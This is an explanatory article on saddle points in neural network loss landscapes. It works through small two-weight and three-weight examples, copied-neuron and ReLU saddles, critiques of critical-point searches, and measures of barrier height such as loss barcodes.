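# Saddle points in neural network loss landscapes: finding them with path searches, and what their height says about training

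## Loss surfaces, critical points and saddles

A neural network is a function with many adjustable settings, called weights. Training changes the weights to bring the function's outputs closer to a set of examples, and the training loss measures the remaining disagreement as a single number. The loss surface, or loss landscape, is the graph of that number over every possible setting of the weights. For a network with two weights, it is a hilly surface above a plane. For a network with a billion weights, it has a billion horizontal directions and can't be viewed directly, so researchers study particular points on it, such as minima and saddles.

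A saddle is a point where the loss surface is level but falls away in some directions and rises in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. Training moves downhill and can slow almost to a standstill near a saddle. Two separately trained networks occupy two low places on the surface, and the lowest crossing between them goes over a saddle. Researchers locate that crossing with a path search, an algorithm that bends a path between the two networks to lower the loss along it. The loss at the crossing is the saddle's height. Whether a high saddle means that a network is hard to train depends on how saddles affect training and on what "hard to train" means.

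### Descent and critical points

The textbook account in Petersen and Zech (2025), *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, treats training as the minimisation of a function of n variables, one per weight. Each of the m training examples pairs an input x with a desired output y, and a common loss is the squared difference between the network's output and y, averaged over the examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its n partial derivatives. Entry i is the slope of the surface when weight i alone changes, and the whole list points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, again and again:

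new weights = old weights − η × gradient

η is the learning rate. Steps can overshoot regions of low loss if it is too large, and training is slow if it is too small. Theorists often let η shrink towards zero, which turns the sequence of steps into a smooth curve down the surface, called the gradient flow. In practice, m can be in the millions, and computing the full gradient at every step takes too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a small random selection of examples, called a mini-batch. The estimate is correct on average but slightly off at each step, so SGD follows the slope with some random noise.

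A smooth function of one variable can have a minimum only where its derivative is zero, and the second derivative then helps to tell a minimum from a maximum. For a loss that depends on n weights, the gradient replaces the derivative, and a critical point is a setting of the weights at which every entry of the gradient is zero. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. The Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second partial derivatives, replaces the second derivative. It has n perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each gives the curvature of the surface in that direction. The surface curves upward along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative ones. If an eigenvalue is zero, the second-order curvature in that direction is zero.

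The remaining definitions follow Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*. At a local minimum no nearby weight setting has a lower loss, and at a global minimum no setting anywhere does. A saddle is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of its Hessian, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves downward. The sublevel set for a value c contains all weight settings whose loss is c or less. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes.

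### The smallest network

Two weights are enough to show all of this. The network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x multiplies its input by one weight and the result by the other. Train it to return its input, y = x, on the single example x = 1. With a customary factor of ½ the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Theorists often return to this example. *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network* (Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra, 2026) builds on it, as does *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025), with a general target in place of 1.

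The loss depends only on the product w₁w₂ and is zero wherever that product equals 1. Those points form a hyperbola with two branches, one through (1, 1) with both weights positive and one through (−1, −1) with both negative. Every point on either branch is a global minimum, and every one of them computes the same function. The partial derivatives are

∂L/∂w₁ = (w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂ and ∂L/∂w₂ = (w₁w₂ − 1)·w₁

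Both partial derivatives are zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. The only other critical point is the origin, w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the loss is ½.

The Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁², and both off-diagonal entries are 2w₁w₂ − 1. At the origin, the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1, so the eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The eigenvalue −1 belongs to the direction in which the two weights grow together. Setting both to t gives a loss of ½(1 − t²)², which falls as t moves away from zero. The eigenvalue +1 belongs to the direction in which they grow with opposite signs, where the loss is ½(1 + t²)² and rises. The origin is therefore a saddle of index 1. At the minimum (1, 1), the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the branch, where the loss stays at its lowest value.

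Adding and subtracting the update rules for the two weights shows how gradient descent behaves near this saddle. Each step multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 + η(1 − w₁w₂) and the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 − η(1 − w₁w₂). If training starts at (0.5, −0.5) with η = 0.1, the sum is zero and stays zero. The difference shrinks by roughly a tenth per step, so the weights converge to the origin along the line w₁ = −w₂. The loss falls from 0.78 toward ½ and never gets below it.

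A run that starts at (0.5, −0.499) looks the same at first, and its loss stays between 0.47 and 0.53 from about step 10 to step 60. But the sum now starts at 0.001 and grows by about 10% per step. It reaches 1 after some 73 steps, and the loss drops below 0.01 about 14 steps later. The loss stays flat for so long and then falls suddenly because the starting point is a thousandth off the line into the saddle.

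The same is true of gradient flow. Lejay and colleagues show that w₁² − w₂² stays constant along the flow, so each run stays on one hyperbola and can reach the origin only if it starts with w₁² = w₂². Two lines satisfy this condition, and runs on w₁ = w₂ move away from the saddle while runs on w₁ = −w₂ move into it. A random start has probability zero of being on the line w₁ = −w₂.

This holds far beyond two weights. A strict saddle is a saddle with at least one direction of negative curvature, meaning a negative eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent with a small fixed learning rate converges to a strict saddle only from a set of starting points with zero volume, provided the saddles are isolated. Later work removed the requirement that saddles be isolated. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025)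 extends the result to a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size during the run. The theorem does not limit how long a saddle can delay a run, and Musat and Boumal note that a nearby saddle "may slow progress" even though it rarely attracts the run.

### A third weight

Put one more weight in the chain, f(x) = w₃·w₂·w₁·x, and keep the task. The loss becomes

L = ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)²

and its derivative with respect to w₁ is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)·w₂w₃, with matching expressions for the others. The origin is again a critical point with loss ½. This time the Hessian there is zero in every entry, because each second derivative still contains at least one weight as a factor. Judged by second derivatives alone, the surface at the origin is perfectly flat.

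The origin is still a saddle. With all three weights set to t, the loss is ½(1 − t³)², which falls as t increases from zero and rises as t decreases from zero. This descent first appears in the third derivative. A saddle like this, where no direction has negative curvature, is called non-strict. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (Innocenti, Singh and colleagues, 2024) ranks saddles by the lowest-order derivative that shows the descent. A first-order saddle is strict, a second-order saddle first shows its descent in the third derivative, and so on. Each extra layer in such a chain raises the order of the origin by one.

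The slope near the saddle is much smaller in the three-weight network. With every weight at 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves each weight by about 0.001 in the two-weight network and by 0.00001, a hundred times less, in the three-weight network. Wendin and Altafini warn that descent near non-strict saddles may slow so much that a training run stops too early.

The guarantee about random starts also fails. Musat and Boumal give f(x) = x³ as a counterexample. Its slope and second derivative are both zero at x = 0, and the function decreases without bound to the left. Yet gradient descent with a learning rate of at most ⅓ converges to 0 from every start between 0 and 1. The three-weight network happens to avoid this problem, and almost every start escapes the origin, though slowly. Its gradient flow keeps the differences w₁² − w₂² and w₂² − w₃² constant, so a start can converge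 to the origin only if its three weights have exactly equal absolute values and a negative product.

The three-weight network also has strict saddles, such as the points (c, 0, 0) with c ≠ 0. All three partial derivatives vanish there too, and the loss is again ½, but the Hessian has eigenvalues c, −c and 0. The downward curvature weakens as c approaches zero. The lines of strict saddles meet at the non-strict saddle.

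The usual way to escape a saddle is to add some randomness to the updates, which Petersen and Zech note will eventually produce a step in the right direction. SGD does not supply this randomness at the origin. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) points out that the gradient there is zero for each training example separately, so every mini-batch gradient is zero too and SGD has no noise.

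All of these definitions assume a smooth surface, but many real networks apply the ReLU function, max(x, 0), between layers, and it has a kink at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) still treats the origin as a critical point, even though the loss is not differentiable there and so cannot be analyzed by polynomial approximation, including with the Hessian.

### Dividing saddles and saddles met in descent

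In the two-weight network, the origin lies between the two branches of minima, and any path from one branch to the other must climb to the origin's loss of ½. Training runs that start from small weights, or from weights of nearly opposite value, also pass near the origin, where their loss plateaus but does not rise.

A saddle's first role is as a dividing saddle, where separate regions of low loss meet. In the flood picture, when the water is below ½, the sublevel set of the two-weight network consists of two separate lakes, one around each branch. At ½ they touch at the origin. *Barcodes as Summary of Loss Function Topology* (2019) describes the general rule that separate pieces of the sublevel set merge at saddles of index 1. At such a saddle, the loss curves downward along a single line, whose two ends can lead into different lakes.

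A saddle can slow gradient descent without separating two minima, as long as the gradient near it is small and the run passes close to it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a 2024 study of how a pattern-copying circuit forms in language models, gives an example similar to the three-weight network. Its toy loss contains a product of three vectors, has a saddle where all three are zero, and shows a long plateau before a sudden drop. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) study the same kind of delay in deep networks that start from small weights, and note that Hessian-based descriptions can miss it entirely.

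In the three-weight network, a path between minima and a training run can encounter different saddles. The minima form four separate sheets, one for each pattern of signs with a positive product. A path from one sheet to another can cross at a strict saddle such as (1, 0, 0) without coming near the origin, while a run with tiny initial weights starts very close to the origin.

The height of either kind of saddle is the loss at the saddle. For a dividing saddle, this is how high the loss must rise on the way from one minimum to another. A descending run reaches the other kind of saddle from above, and the height is the loss at which the run slows down. In these small networks both heights are ½, but they need not be equal in general.

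### What difficult training can mean

Sun and colleagues split the error of a trained network on new data into parts, which separates three problems that are all called difficult training. One part is the gap between the loss a run would reach if it continued forever and the lowest possible loss. If this gap is large, training is stuck at a high loss, for instance in a poor local minimum. Another part is the gap between the loss when training stops and the loss it would eventually reach. If this gap is large, training is slow. A third part, the generalisation error, concerns the difference between results on the training examples and on new ones, and it can be large even when the training loss is zero.

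A temporary delay can do as much harm as a permanent one, because training stops when the computing budget runs out. Rawal and DeWeese point out that the finished model lacks whatever the network has not learned by then. From the outside, a run that stops on a plateau looks the same as one that has settled in a poor minimum.

A single training run can also be delayed early and do poorly on new data later, for different reasons. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) follows a minimal layered network through two million steps of gradient descent on 100 examples. The run first slows on a plateau near a region of saddles, then passes close to optimal weights, and finally settles on an overfitted solution, which reproduces accidents of the training examples. Noise in the examples barely changes the early part of the run and affects it noticeably only late, long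 after the run has left the saddles.

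## What kinds of saddle neural networks have

The saddles of the two-weight and three-weight networks arise because the layers multiply each other. Larger networks have these saddles too, as well as saddles that arise because two neurons in a layer can do the same job. ReLU networks also have saddles at kinks in the loss.

### Saddles from multiplying layers

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no activation function in between. In 1989 Baldi and Hornik proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer and a squared loss is a global minimum. Later proofs showed that every other critical point is a strict saddle. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) recounts this history and classifies the critical points for any number of layers.

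They begin with a formula for the loss at a critical point. The predictions of ordinary linear regression vary along several independent directions. Write λᵢ for the sum of squares along direction i, with the largest first. At a critical point the network fits some set S of these directions exactly and ignores the rest, and its loss is

L = (sum of squared targets) − (sum of λᵢ over the directions in S)

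S can have at most as many members as the narrowest layer has neurons. So in a linear network, the data and the width of the narrowest layer determine the height of every saddle.

*Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, a doctoral thesis by Frye (2020), uses a small linear autoencoder as a test problem. The network learns to reproduce its input through a narrower layer. It has 4 hidden neurons and 16 inputs, with variances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16. Each choice of at most four of the 16 input directions gives a family of critical points, for a total of 2,517 families. A network that fits none of the directions outputs zero and has a loss of 8.5, the average variance. The global minimum fits the four directions with variances 13 to 16 and has a loss of about 4.9. A network that fits the directions with variances 1, 14, 15 and 16 has a loss of about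 5.6 and is at a strict saddle, because the loss falls as the network gradually replaces the direction with variance 1 with the one with variance 13.

With more than one hidden layer, some saddles are non-strict. They occur only where the network fits the r largest directions and has room for more. To fit one more, every layer must be able to carry r + 1 independent directions. If three of the weight matrices have rank r, and so carry only r directions, changing any two leaves the third as a bottleneck. The loss can then fall only if all three change together. Second derivatives involve at most two layers at a time, so they don't show this descent. For every pair of layers, the exact condition of Achour and colleagues compares r with the ranks of the matrix products that remain when that pair is left out.

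The three-weight network fits this rule. At its origin all three weights are zero and the saddle is non-strict, while at (c, 0, 0) only two are zero and the saddle is strict. Achour and colleagues expect non-strict saddles to be much rarer than strict ones, but non-strict saddles can delay training for longer. The researchers trained a five-layer linear network with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size of each weight, and started each run at a distance from a saddle of about 10% of the saddle's norm. The runs left strict saddles quickly but typically needed many epochs (passes through the data) to leave non-strict ones.

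### Saddles from copied neurons

A hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight a adds a·σ(w·x) to the network's output, where σ is the activation function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of k neurons has k! orderings, so each minimum with k distinct neurons is one of k! minima that differ only in neuron order.

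Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, found a related source of critical points. They start from a small network at a critical point and replace one neuron, with input weights w and output weight a, by two copies. Both copies keep the input weights w, and their output weights are γa and (1 − γ)a. The copies' contributions add up to the original neuron's for any number γ, so the loss is the same along a line of weight settings.

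Every point on that line is also critical. Let e be the network's output minus the target for one example. Since the small network is at a critical point, sums over the training examples satisfy

Σ e·σ(w·x) = 0 and a·Σ e·σ′(w·x)·x = 0

In the larger network, the derivative with respect to either copy's output weight is proportional to the first sum. The derivatives with respect to the copies' input weights equal the second expression multiplied by γ for one copy and 1 − γ for the other. All of these derivatives are zero.

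Whether these points are saddles depends on what happens when the copies separate. Move their input weights apart by a small vector u, keeping the average (weighted by γ and 1 − γ) fixed. The first-order changes cancel, and the change in the loss is proportional to

γ(1 − γ)·uᵀMu, with M = a·Σ e·σ″(w·x)·x·xᵀ

If uᵀMu is positive for some u and negative for others, some separation lowers the loss at every γ except 0 and 1, and the line consists of strict saddles. If the small network was at a local minimum and uᵀMu is positive for every u, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles. If uᵀMu is instead negative for every u, the points with γ between 0 and 1 are saddles and the rest are local minima.

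The point γ = ½ shows how copied neurons create dividing saddles. The two neurons are identical there, so swapping them changes nothing. If the loss falls when neuron 1 moves by u/2 and neuron 2 by −u/2, it falls equally when they move the other way. The two descents end at networks that differ only in the order of these two neurons, and the saddle between them has exactly the loss of the smaller network.

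The construction also works in deeper networks. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) adds the copy to any hidden layer and leaves the activations of all the original neurons unchanged. In some cases, no point on the line is a saddle. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) covers neurons whose output does not change when their input weights change slightly, such as a ReLU neuron that is switched off for every training example. If the small network is at a local minimum, every way of splitting such a neuron gives another local minimum.

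Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, measured how often training ends on these lines. They trained networks of one to five hidden neurons to fit a function of two inputs, using gradient flow until convergence. Without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), 10% to 30% of random starts ended at a local minimum with duplicated neurons. Networks of different sizes reached identical losses because they computed identical functions. With bias terms, the lines had almost no local minima and consisted almost entirely of saddles, which training escapes.

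### Channels that run alongside the saddle lines

Martinelli and colleagues also found channels parallel to the saddle lines, where the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly. As a training run moves along a channel, the input weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions.

Growing weights can still give a well-behaved function. Suppose that two neurons have input weights 0.01 apart and output weights of +100 and −100. Their sum is a difference divided by a small step, which is close to a derivative of σ. If the gap halves and the output weights double, the approximation gets better. In the limit the pair computes

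c·σ(w·x) + (v·x)·σ′(w·x)

where c is the sum of the two output weights and v points along the difference between the input weights. The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function v·x multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. For the softplus activation, log(1 + eᶻ), that factor lies between 0 and 1. No finite pair of ordinary neurons computes this function exactly, so the loss can go on improving while the weights diverge.

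To see how a training run enters a channel, Martinelli and colleagues trained a network with three hidden neurons to a minimum and duplicated one neuron with γ = 1.5. They then pushed the enlarged network off the saddle line in both directions and continued training. One run ended at an ordinary minimum with finite weights. The other entered a channel, and its updates became parallel to the saddle line.

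Training from ordinary random starts had a substantial probability of leading to a channel on every dataset tested. This happened more often when the target function was rough, and it happened in networks with several hidden layers as well as one. Losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. From the loss curve, a run in a channel looks as if it has settled in a flat minimum, but the loss is still falling and there may be no critical point nearby. A barrier measured from the end of a training run may therefore not start at a minimum.

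### ReLU networks and escape neurons

The matrix M contains the second derivative of the activation function. For ReLU this is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist, so the test for copied neurons fails. Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, worked out a replacement test for networks with one hidden layer and a squared loss.

The loss has a kink wherever a neuron's input weights are perpendicular to a training input, because the neuron is then at the threshold between on and off for that example. Wu and colleagues therefore define stationary points by one-sided slopes instead of a zero gradient. A point is stationary if the loss has no negative one-sided slope in any direction. By this definition, zero is a stationary point of |x| but not of −|x|, which matches where gradient descent stalls.

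An escape neuron is defined at a stationary point by what happens when its input weights turn, that is, move perpendicular to their current direction. For at least one such turn two things must hold:

- The loss has zero slope in that direction.
- The resulting change in the neuron's activation is correlated with the error on at least one of the network's outputs.

For a network with one output, the slope of the loss is the neuron's output weight times this correlation. If the slope is zero and the correlation is not, the output weight must be zero. An escape neuron therefore contributes nothing currently but would be useful if it turned. Turning it slightly and giving it a small output weight of the right sign lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the step, much as at a strict saddle.

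Wu and colleagues proved that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. If the network has one output, a stationary point with an escape neuron is never a local minimum. With several outputs, the slopes from different outputs can cancel, so a local minimum may contain an escape neuron, though Wu and colleagues argue that this is rare.

If a one-output ReLU network is at a local minimum, splitting a neuron with a non-zero output weight into two copies, each with a positive share of that weight, leaves the larger network at a local minimum too. This follows from the theorem because neither copy has a zero output weight, so there is no escape neuron. As long as both copies are active on the same examples, together they can compute only what one neuron could. In a smooth network, the copies can often lower the loss by separating.

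### The argument from random surfaces

These constructions show that saddles exist, but not whether a typical critical point is a saddle or a minimum. In the 2010s an argument from statistical physics seemed to settle this question. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014).

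A critical point is a minimum only if the surface curves upward in every direction, meaning that all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive. A network with n weights has n eigenvalues. If each were independently as likely to be positive as negative, all of them would be positive with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 weights and 1 in 10³⁰ for 100. The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent, but the probability that all of them are positive still falls at least exponentially with n.

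In 2007 Bray and Dean calculated how the eigenvalues of the Hessian at a critical point depend on the point's height, for Gaussian random surfaces. These are random functions whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The eigenvalues form a semicircle, like those of a large symmetric random matrix, but the semicircle is shifted from zero by an amount that depends on the height. At low heights the whole semicircle lies to the right of zero and the point is a minimum. Higher up, it moves left and more eigenvalues become negative. On such a surface nearly all local minima are close in height to the global minimum, and critical points far above it are saddles with many directions of descent.

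Dauphin and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow the same pattern. They trained small networks on shrunken versions of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals), and searched for critical points with Newton's method. This method replaces the gradient near the current weights by a linear approximation and jumps to where the approximation is zero:

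step = −H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. Consider a point at distance d from a critical point, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The slope there is λd. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it approaches the critical point if λ is positive and moves away if λ is negative. Newton's method divides the slope by λ and moves by −d in both cases, so it lands on the critical point whatever its index.

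For MNIST they ran 200 searches. Half started near weights from various stages of 20 training runs, with some noise added, and half started near random weights. For CIFAR-10 they started from 100 networks trained for between 10 and 300 epochs. They plotted the loss at each point they found against its index divided by the number of weights. The points lay along a rising curve, with more downward directions at higher loss, as on the random surface. The eigenvalues did not form a semicircle, and a large share were close to zero, but their distribution did shift left as the loss rose.

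They concluded that saddles, rather than poor local minima, are the main obstacle in training large networks, and proposed the saddle-free Newton method to escape them. It divides the slope by the absolute value of λ, so it moves away from a saddle along the directions that curve downward. On a deep autoencoder for MNIST, SGD stalled at an error of 1.0, and switching to the new method lowered it to 0.57; the previous best was 0.69. The improvement does not show that SGD had stalled at a saddle, because dividing by |λ| also speeds up descent along gently sloping directions that curve upward.

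Later theoretical work has weakened the random-surface argument. The semicircle distribution has almost no eigenvalues at exactly zero, but Frye points out that neural networks have many. Pennington and Bahri added a second kind of random matrix to account for them, and still predicted that minima have low loss. But in 2019 Ding, Li and Sun proved that poor local minima exist in networks of any width for many activation functions, even if ordinary training seldom ends in one. The experiment was later challenged too.

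### Gradient-flat points

Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) ran similar searches in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, and most of the searches never reached a critical point. Newton's method needs to solve Hp = −g for the step p, where H is the Hessian and g is the gradient. If H has zero eigenvalues, there may be no solution, and the usual fix is to choose the shortest step that solves the equation as nearly as possible. But if the gradient lies entirely in the null space of H, the vectors that H multiplies to zero, that step is zero and the search stops even though the gradient is not zero.

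Such a point, with g ≠ 0 but Hg = 0, is called gradient-flat. The paper's definition also includes critical points, where g = 0. A simpler search, which minimises ½|g|² by gradient descent, has the same flaw because the gradient of ½|g|² is Hg.

Their example has two variables:

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

Its partial derivatives are x³ − 6x + 9 and 3.6y³ + 10y. Both are zero only at (−3, 0), the minimum. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 3x² − 6 and 10.8y² + 10. The first entry is zero at x = ±√2, and the null space there is the x direction. The gradient points along x when y = 0, so the gradient-flat points are (±√2, 0).

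At (√2, 0) the slope in the x direction is 9 − 4√2, or about 3.3, so gradient descent continues downhill from there to the minimum. A plain Newton search is erratic nearby. If it starts at (2, 0), its next two values of x are 1.17 and 3.04, and its fifth step takes x past 70. Practical searches prevent such jumps by accepting a step only if it makes the gradient smaller. But the gradient is smaller at (√2, 0) than anywhere around it, so many searches settle there. Their squared gradient norm levels off at about 11, which can look like zero on a plot that begins in the thousands.

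Frye tested the methods on a linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known. A run counted as reaching a critical point if its squared gradient norm fell below 10⁻¹⁰. Newton-MR, a modern variant of Newton's method, succeeded in 80% of runs, a damped Newton method similar to the one in the 2014 study in 45%, and minimising the gradient norm in 35%. The strict threshold mattered because unconverged points gave a misleading relation between loss and index. When Frye plotted points taken straight from training runs, they formed an upward-bending curve like the published ones for non-linear networks, although the true relation for the linear autoencoder is a straight line.

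The researchers then gave the autoencoder a non-linear activation function and trained it on 10,000 digit images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. They ran Newton-MR 100 times from points along the training runs, with these results after 500 iterations:

| Where the search ended | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Probably at a critical point | 14% |
| In a gradient-flat region | 28% |
| Neither | 58% |

A gradient-flat region is a set of points where nearly all of the gradient lies in the null space of the Hessian. The search passed through such a region in 89 of the 100 runs, including some that ended elsewhere. On a classifier, about 90% of runs also passed through one, though fewer ended in one. On a network with 1,160 weights and only 50 training images, 31 of 50 runs encountered gradient-flat points.

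Frye and colleagues plotted loss against index at the most gradient-flat point of each run and got the same curve as Dauphin and colleagues: a rising, upward-bending band with no minima at high loss. Most of these points were not critical, which undermines the 2014 experiment more than the share of failed runs does. The few probable critical points did not follow the curve. They had only a few downward directions despite their high loss, which equalled that of a network with constant output. In the network with 50 images, one of them was a poor local minimum.

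Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient they required, so we can't be certain where their 2014 searches stopped. Frye wrote that the results "need an asterisk". Part of the relation between index and loss still holds. In linear networks, the formulas prove that index and loss at critical points rise together. In small non-linear networks, low-gradient regions at high loss curve downward in more directions than those at low loss. This describes the surface that training passes through, and it is consistent with training rarely getting trapped. But it isn't evidence about the heights of saddles in non-linear networks, since most of the measured points were probably not saddles. The networks in these tests were also tiny. Frye and colleagues expect gradient-flat regions to be more common in larger networks, whose Hessians have more zero eigenvalues.

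### Searching for a saddle of a chosen index

Later single-point methods fix the index in advance. Luo, Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Accelerated high-index saddle dynamics method for searching high-index saddle points*, describe high-index saddle dynamics, which Yin, Zhang and Zhang introduced in 2019. To find a saddle of index k, the algorithm keeps track of the k directions v₁, …, vₖ in which the surface curves downward most strongly, or upward least strongly if there are fewer than k downward ones. It then repeats

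new x = old x − β·(g − 2·Σ (vᵢ·g)·vᵢ)

where x is the current point and β is the step size. The bracket is the gradient with its components along the k chosen directions reversed. The search therefore climbs along those directions and descends along all the others, and it recomputes the directions after every step. For k = 1, it climbs along the floor of a valley towards the pass while sliding down the valley's sides.

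Reversing some components of the gradient does not change its length, so the step is zero only where the gradient is zero. Unlike a Newton search, this search therefore cannot stop at a gradient-flat point. The original method converges slowly when the largest curvature at the saddle is many times the smallest. Luo and colleagues' version adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and converges faster on such problems. They proved that, if the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, the stable resting points of their version are exactly the saddles of index k. One of their test problems is the loss of a neural network.

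The condition on the Hessian excludes many of the saddles described above. Copying a neuron can create a line of saddles with constant loss, where the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue. The search also finds a single saddle near its starting point, without showing which minima lie on either side. Path searches instead start from two trained networks and look for the index-1 saddle between them.

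## Measuring the height of a saddle between two minima

A path search returns a path between two trained networks and the highest loss on it. That loss depends on how well the search went, so the height of the saddle needs a definition that doesn't refer to any particular path.

### The lowest crossing

Every continuous path from a minimum A to a minimum B has a highest point, and many paths climb further than they need to. The height of the saddle between A and B is the lowest peak that any path can have:

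height(A, B) = minimum, over all paths from A to B, of the maximum loss along the path

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) applied this definition of height to image classifiers in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. The barrier is the height minus the loss at the minimum where the path starts. If A has a loss of 0.02, B has a loss of 0.05 and the height is 0.20, the barrier is 0.18 from A and 0.15 from B.

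The flood picture gives the same height. While the water level is below this height, every path from A to B leaves the water somewhere, so A and B are in different lakes. Once the level reaches the height, some path stays under water all the way, and the two lakes, which are separate pieces of the sublevel set, merge.

In the two-weight network, with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², w₁ is positive on one branch of minima and negative on the other. Since w₁ changes continuously along a path, any path between the branches passes through a point where w₁ = 0. The loss there is ½, so no path can peak below ½. The straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) peaks at exactly ½, at the origin, so the saddle's height is ½.

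This argument used no derivatives, and the min-max definition needs only a continuous loss, so it also covers ReLU networks. But a lowest path may not exist if paths keep improving as their weights grow without limit. Akhtiamov and Thomson (2022), in *Connectedness of loss landscapes via the lens of Morse theory*, suggest adding a very small penalty on the squared weights, which confines the problem to a large ball in weight space.

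Lakes merge only at saddles of index 1 if the surface is smooth and its critical points have no zero eigenvalues. Chemists call this the Murrell–Laidler theorem, and Niroomand, Dicks and colleagues (2024) apply it to loss surfaces in *Insights into machine learning models from chemical physics*. Akhtiamov and Thomson explain why lakes don't merge at saddles of higher index. At an index-2 saddle, for example, the downward directions form a disc whose rim is already under water. The rim is a single closed curve, so it lies in one lake, and water rising past the saddle doesn't join that lake to another.

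The index can mislead when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. At the origin of the three-weight network the Hessian is zero, so the index is 0, but the regions of lower loss around all four sheets of minima meet there, at a loss of ½. *Barcodes as summary of loss function's topology* (Barannikov, Korotin and colleagues, 2019) defines a 1-saddle without using the Hessian, as a point around which the region of lower loss is in more than one piece, however small the neighbourhood.

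Adding one hidden neuron can remove the barrier between two minima. Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved that every sublevel set of a linear network's loss is connected if each hidden layer has more neurons than the smaller of the input and output layers. The two-weight network has one input, one hidden neuron and one output, so it is one neuron short of this condition.

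Suppose the network has a second hidden neuron with both weights at zero, and the first neuron starts at (1, 1). Raising the second neuron's input weight to 1 changes nothing because its output weight is zero. The first neuron's output weight can then fall to 0 while the second's rises to 1 at the same rate, so the network's output stays the same. The first neuron now contributes nothing, so its input weight can move from 1 to −1. Finally, its output weight can fall to −1 while the second neuron's returns to 0. The first neuron has moved from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), and the loss has been zero throughout.

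Freeman and Bruna also showed that if the sublevel set is connected at every level, every strict local minimum is a global one. The converse is false, because in the two-weight network every local minimum is global but the sublevel set is in two pieces at levels below ½. A run that ends on either branch has already reached a global minimum, so the barrier between the branches does not harm training.

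### Loss barcodes

For a run that is stuck at a minimum p, the relevant height is the one it must reach before it can get to a lower loss, wherever that lower loss may be. Barannikov and several of the same colleagues developed this idea for larger networks in *Loss Barcode* (2020), whose current version dates from March 2026. They define

h(p) = minimum, over all paths from p to a point with loss below L(p), of the maximum loss along the path

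The bar of p is the interval [L(p), h(p)], and its length is the smallest rise in loss needed to get from p to a point with lower loss. No point has lower loss than the global minimum, so its bar never ends. The loss barcode is the set of all these bars.

The rising flood produces the barcode. A bar begins when a new lake appears at a minimum. When two lakes meet, the bar of the one with the higher bottom ends, and the other continues. Topologists call this the elder rule, because the lake with the lower bottom appeared first. A path from p to a lower loss first exists when p's lake joins a deeper one, so the bar for p ends at h(p). Barannikov and colleagues showed in 2019 that this pairs each minimum other than the global one with its own 1-saddle. The number of bars that cross a given level is the number of lakes at that level.

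The saddle paired with a minimum need not be the nearest one. Suppose that three minima lie in a row:

- X has loss 0.10.
- A pass at 0.60 separates X from Z, which has loss 0.30.
- A pass at 0.40 separates Z from Y, which has loss 0.20.

The only pass next to Y is at 0.40 and leads to Z, which has a higher loss than Y. The lakes of Y and Z merge there, and Z's bar ends. The combined lake reaches X only at 0.60, through a saddle on the far side of Z. That saddle is paired with Y, so Y's bar is [0.20, 0.60].

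Local curvature doesn't determine the length of a bar. The Hessian at Y depends only on the surface arbitrarily close to Y, so raising the pass from 0.60 to 6 could leave it unchanged. Curvature also depends on the choice of coordinates, while the barcode stays the same under any continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse.

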